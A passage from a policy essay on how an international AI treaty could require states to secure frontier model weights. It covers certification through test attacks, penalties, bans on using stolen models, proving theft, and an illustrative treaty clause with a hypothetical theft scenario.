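A developer that found security too expensive could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights, so the treaty would also need to ban the publication of covered models. Most known frontier Chinese models have open weights, according to Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief from a group that runs a leadership incubator. At first, American companies would bear most of the cost of security and the publication ban would mostly restrict Chinese companies, which might be the basis of a bargain.

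A treaty that used only training compute to decide which models need protection would not cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues uses capability instead, but lets each developer set the threshold at which its models need protection. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard, but under a treaty a developer could save a lot of money on security by setting the threshold too high.

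A better rule would cover every unpublished model above the compute threshold unless the treaty's technical body exempts it. The technical body could add smaller models with dangerous abilities. The rule should also cover models that a company uses only internally, along with saved checkpoints, compressed copies and fine-tuned versions, because any of these might be worth stealing.

### An outcome or a list of controls?

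A treaty could require an outcome, such as withstanding an OC5 attacker, or list the controls that each site must have. The parties want the outcome, but it is extremely hard to demonstrate.

Suppose the treaty says that an attack of a given class must succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. Testers make *n* independent attempts, and all of them fail. They can be 95 per cent confident that the site meets the standard only when

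0.9ⁿ < 0.05

which takes 29 attempts. At the upper end of RAND's budgets, 29 OC4 operations would cost $290 million and 29 OC5 operations would cost $29 billion, and each OC5 operation could last several years. Even then, the testers might lack the secret tools of a real intelligence service, and repeated attempts on one site wouldn't be truly independent.

To save time, the developer could give testers an employee's account or control of one server, and they would try to reach the weights from there. This suits a treaty because a leading state will probably get in somewhere. The test would show whether the inner defences work, but not how often a whole operation would succeed.

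Inspectors can check a list of controls much more easily, but lists go out of date. The IAEA guidance dates from 2011, and in March 2026 NTI (2026) was still recommending measures for its replacement. A list for AI would have to be updated much more often.

The treaty's security standard would also have to be acceptable to both the United States and China. Thiergart and colleagues based their draft on a US government catalogue of security controls, US intelligence rules for secure rooms and National Security Agency specifications for shielding. China is unlikely to adopt American intelligence standards unchanged. Negotiators could restate many of these requirements in neutral terms, for example by specifying how much radio emission may escape from a room.

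The most workable option is probably to put the required security outcome in the treaty and the controls in an annex. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a useful procedure for updating the annex. The head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The head could use the same power to change security controls when someone discovers a new method of attack. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice already combines security goals with controls, independent testing and simulated attacks.

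### Who certifies, and on what evidence?

Under the SL5 draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its buildings. A rival state would have little reason to trust that accreditation. A national agency would be more independent and might know from experience how OC5 attackers work, but it could go easy on its own country's companies or want a secret copy of the weights.

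A rival state has the skill to find weaknesses in a site's security, but it shouldn't be the certifier. If its testers found a flaw, their government might keep it secret and exploit it. The testers could also fail a secure site to delay the other side's research. A pass or a fail from the rival would therefore be hard to interpret.

A neutral body would have less reason to cheat, but it would struggle to recruit people with the right experience and no ties to either side. Anyone who obtained its files could also learn how to break into every covered site. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Chinese government would receive the technical body's record of any weakness in an American data centre, so security findings would need an exception to the draft's information-sharing rule.

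The parties could instead divide the work. The rival's inspectors would check a few physical controls, such as the cap on outbound data, while taking precautions against leaks. A national agency would carry out the test attacks. A joint panel would set the rules for the attacks, observe enough of them to judge whether they were serious, and release only a verdict.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends something similar for testing the technology that would verify an AI agreement. The parties would agree in advance on the attackers to simulate, disclose who paid for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. For sensitive assessments, a cleared or jointly trusted panel would protect the methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. Daley accepts that the arrangement fails if the parties don't trust the panel.

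The nuclear security counterpart to a test attack is a force-on-force exercise. Trained staff simulate an assault that matches the official description of the threat, according to *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, workshop material on the IAEA guidance.

AI security still lacks agreed rules for such tests. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields helped choose and rank what the field should do next. Specifications for top-tier test attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells these services and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but a treaty body should still be careful about letting firms that sell audits write the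 auditing rules.

### What should follow from a failure?

If every failure led to sanctions, developers would try to hide their weaknesses. A developer that fails an honest test should get a deadline to fix the problem, and should lock the weights in encrypted offline storage until it does. A developer or government that lies, obstructs the testers or misses the deadline should face heavier penalties. A victim of weight theft that met all the requirements shouldn't be penalized, because a penalty would give it a reason to conceal the theft.

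In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the executive council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a state give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending stronger action. But penalizing a superpower would be difficult, because the United States or China could veto a penalty against itself.

Following the IAEA model wouldn't make weight security enforceable. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can't punish a state, only report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a pessimistic case in which states can't halt each other's AI development, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

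A treaty could avoid part of the veto problem by having security certificates expire unless both sides renewed them, much as Scher and colleagues' draft requires both sides to approve reported training runs. A disagreement would then stop the developer instead of blocking the penalty. Either government could refuse renewal for commercial or political reasons, but an appeal to the joint panel, with a short deadline, would make this harder.

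Other states could apply economic pressure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that countries might ban imports of AI from uncertified states, much as they refuse flights from places that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. Daley mentions more intensive inspections and the suspension of market access. These measures would hurt a company that sells AI services abroad, but not a secret military project.

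### When should the duty apply?

The duty could apply before training, for as long as a state holds a model, or only after some trigger.

| Form of the duty | Models it protects | Response to failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of permission to train | New ones | Refuse or pause the training run | Misses existing models |
| Condition of keeping a model | New and existing ones | Move the weights to sealed storage | No one can confirm that there are no other copies |
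| Readiness to activate on a trigger | Future dangerous ones | Stop further development until the site is ready | Weights are exposed during the switch |

*Certified Safe* works out the first option for a US regulator. Data centres could earn certification up to a given security level, based on which attackers they can resist. Before training, the developer would forecast the model's abilities at several points in the run, and the regulator would use the forecast to set the required level of protection. If the model turned out much more capable than forecast, the developer would have to improve security, and the regulator could pause the run.

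This gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high means paying for protection they don't need and forecasting too low risks a pause. But the scheme would be of limited use in a treaty that bans most large training runs, because the models most worth stealing might already exist.

A treaty could make security a condition of keeping a model. The obvious penalty for failing to meet it is deletion, but other states can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Sealed storage would be easier for the owner to accept, because the model could be used again later, but other states still couldn't verify that no copies remained outside storage.

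Readiness is the least burdensome requirement at first, since a developer can keep working normally until the trigger. Thiergart and colleagues begin with the items that take years to arrange, such as suitable buildings and chips with the necessary protections. Inspectors could check for these long before a developer activated full SL5 security. They could also require a practice activation every year to test whether the developer could carry out its plan.

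The trigger could be a high score on a test of AI research ability. Even at a prepared developer, the weights might then lack SL5 protection for up to six months, and a rival that learned of the trigger would hurry to steal them. Locking the weights away until SL5 protection was in place would remove much of this risk, but the developer couldn't use its best model during that time.

A treaty could combine these options by making readiness compulsory from the start, requiring a certified site for every new run, and requiring any model that exceeds the level its site is certified for to go into storage.

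### The rival gains from weak security

Under a compute treaty, a state may want its rival to obey the limits on chips but leave its weights vulnerable to theft by spies. Most arms control agreements don't have this problem, because each side wants the other to follow all the rules.

Ignoring the cost of security and the risk from other thieves, a state gains from strict security on both sides if

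*p* × *L* > *q* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival steals the country's model, *L* is what the country would lose, *q* is the chance that the country could steal the rival's model, and *G* is what it would gain. The country with the better models has more to lose and less to gain. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that basis, the United States should want a strict clause more than China does.

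China would therefore probably want something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. If China could use an American model through a monitored service, it would have less reason to steal a copy. It would still have some reason, because the United States could cut off the service but not a stolen copy.

The weaker side has some reasons of its own to support the clause. It may not want terrorists or a hostile neighbour to steal its rival's model, and it might later overtake that rival and have more to protect.

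Without a duty to secure weights, a government could also exploit a loophole by deliberately leaving a model exposed, letting an ally take it and calling the transfer a theft.

### Duties on the thief

A treaty could fill the gap in Scher and colleagues' draft by forbidding members to copy, run, modify or pass on another member's unpublished model without permission. It would also have to exclude these acts from the cyber operations the draft allows for verification.

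An intelligence agency willing to steal a model would probably also be willing to break a treaty's ban on running stolen models. But a cloud company might refuse to host a model if doing so broke the treaty. An explicit ban would also make it much clearer that an employee who reported the use of a stolen model was entitled to protection. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and offering them and their families asylum, but mainly for reporting violations of the agreement, and running a stolen model might not currently count as one.

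States should also have to report thefts. The draft already requires a state that discovers a banned training run to report and halt it. A similar rule could require a government to report finding another country's weights at one of its companies or agencies. Victims would have to report too, although they might hesitate because a report could embarrass them or reveal how they detected the spying. Reporting confidentially to the joint panel would reduce those risks.

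### How would anyone prove a breach?

The victim's records might show that a file had left its network, but identifying the thief often requires secret intelligence that the victim doesn't want to disclose. Proving that a state has the model is easier. If inspectors had access to the suspect's copy, a computer in a sealed room could compare its weights with the original and report only whether they matched. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, so a close match would be strong evidence of copying. Light fine-tuning or compression wouldn't hide the resemblance, though extensive retraining might.

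The treaty could avoid this argument by requiring the operator of any covered model to show how it trained the model or who supplied it. The accuser would then only have to show that the operator had no acceptable explanation. The methods Baker and colleagues propose for checking training records could help, but only at sites inspectors know about.

Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections for hidden sites. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If the council agrees to an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people who leave. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

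These deadlines are fast enough for a building with thousands of chips, which would be hard to empty in a day, but an operator running a stolen model on two servers could erase it in minutes. An accused superpower could also veto the inspection. Proof that a superpower had stolen a model would probably have to come from a defector, or from the superpower using the model on a larger scale.

### An illustrative clause

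The following clause is an illustration written for this discussion. It doesn't come from any existing proposal.

1. Each Party keeps its covered models only at registered sites with a certificate of resistance to the class of attacker that the Security Annex sets for each model. No Party publishes a covered model's weights.
2. Certificates last 12 months. Renewal requires test attacks under rules set by the Joint Panel, which gives other Parties only its verdict.
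3. If a certificate lapses, the Party stops using the model and seals every copy in encrypted offline storage until the site passes.
4. No Party copies, runs, alters or passes on another Party's covered model without permission, including for verification.
5. A Party that runs a covered model shows, on request, how it trained or lawfully obtained it.
6. A Party that discovers a theft, whether as victim or holder, reports it to the Joint Panel within 72 hours. A victim that met paragraph 1 is not in breach because of the theft.

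Suppose State A's developer has a valid certificate. Three months later, State B bribes an employee to carry the weights out on a few drives, and nobody notices. State B runs one copy on two servers in an ordinary office.

Paragraph 1 may have made the theft more difficult, but State A's records still show full compliance, and its certificate could be renewed at the end of the year if the testers try routes other than the one used in the theft. State B has broken paragraphs 4 and 6 without disclosing it. Paragraph 5 doesn't help because no one knows to ask about the office, so no violation is on record.

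The clause is more effective if State B wants to use the model widely, because State B would then have to move it to a declared data centre, where inspectors could ask about its origin. State B's staff could also report the theft. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that someone did so, the chance of discovery within five years would be about 41 per cent. If the model can automate AI research, State B might by then have used it to find training methods that need much less compute.

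A treaty with this clause should therefore plan for undetected theft. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a review conference every three years, where officials could ask whether the compute limits would still be low enough if a rival already had the most capable covered model.

The treaty could also collapse if State A discovered that State B had stolen its weights. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members need time to respond before an outsider can build one and catch up. A thief can start using stolen weights much sooner. If State A had to wait four months to withdraw, or the 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft, it might break the treaty instead. The treaty could let State A respond at once in a limited way, for example by cutting State B off from shared AI services.

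### Arguments for and against an explicit requirement

The strongest reason to include a duty to secure weights is that the treaty may otherwise rely on something none of its members has promised to do. A written requirement would give governments a legal basis for regulating their developers. It would also make them start early on the buildings and hardware, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends.

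Critics could reply that an SL5 requirement might prevent any agreement, because no one can meet it yet. Daley describes how a dispute over inspections contributed to the failure of a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could similarly present impossible demands as engineering requirements. A demand that everyone reach SL5 before any treaty is signed could easily be used this way.

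Drafters could reduce this danger by phasing in the levels. The treaty might first require SL3 for models in use and sealed storage for the most dangerous models, then set dates for SL4 and SL5. Models in use would remain exposed to state attackers for several years, but the parties would at least know this when they decided how much to rely on the treaty.

If the standard were impossible to meet, certifiers would also be under pressure to redefine success, and governments might end up trusting certificates that meant very little. It would be more honest for each certificate to specify the strongest attacker that the testers had simulated. A certificate could then read "tested against OC4" without implying that the site had reached SL5.

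The requirement might also favour rich states. Few countries could afford an SL5 data centre, so it could give the United States and China a permanent monopoly on the best models. The requirement would apply only to states that hold covered models, and others could share a certified site or use models over the internet. This only partly solves the problem, because a country that relies on someone else's model can lose access in a political dispute. Guaranteed access would help, but the country would still be less independent than if it had its own copy.

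The objection about delay is more serious if a pause is urgent. States adopted the amendment to the nuclear protection convention in July 2005, but it didn't enter into force until May 2016, according to the OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing verification methods for the later nuclear test ban.

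A pause on training could begin before the security rules are agreed. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, and they point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Limits on chips could take effect first, with a fixed deadline for agreeing on a security annex. To discourage delay past the deadline, the treaty could suspend all exemptions for large training runs until governments agreed on the annex.
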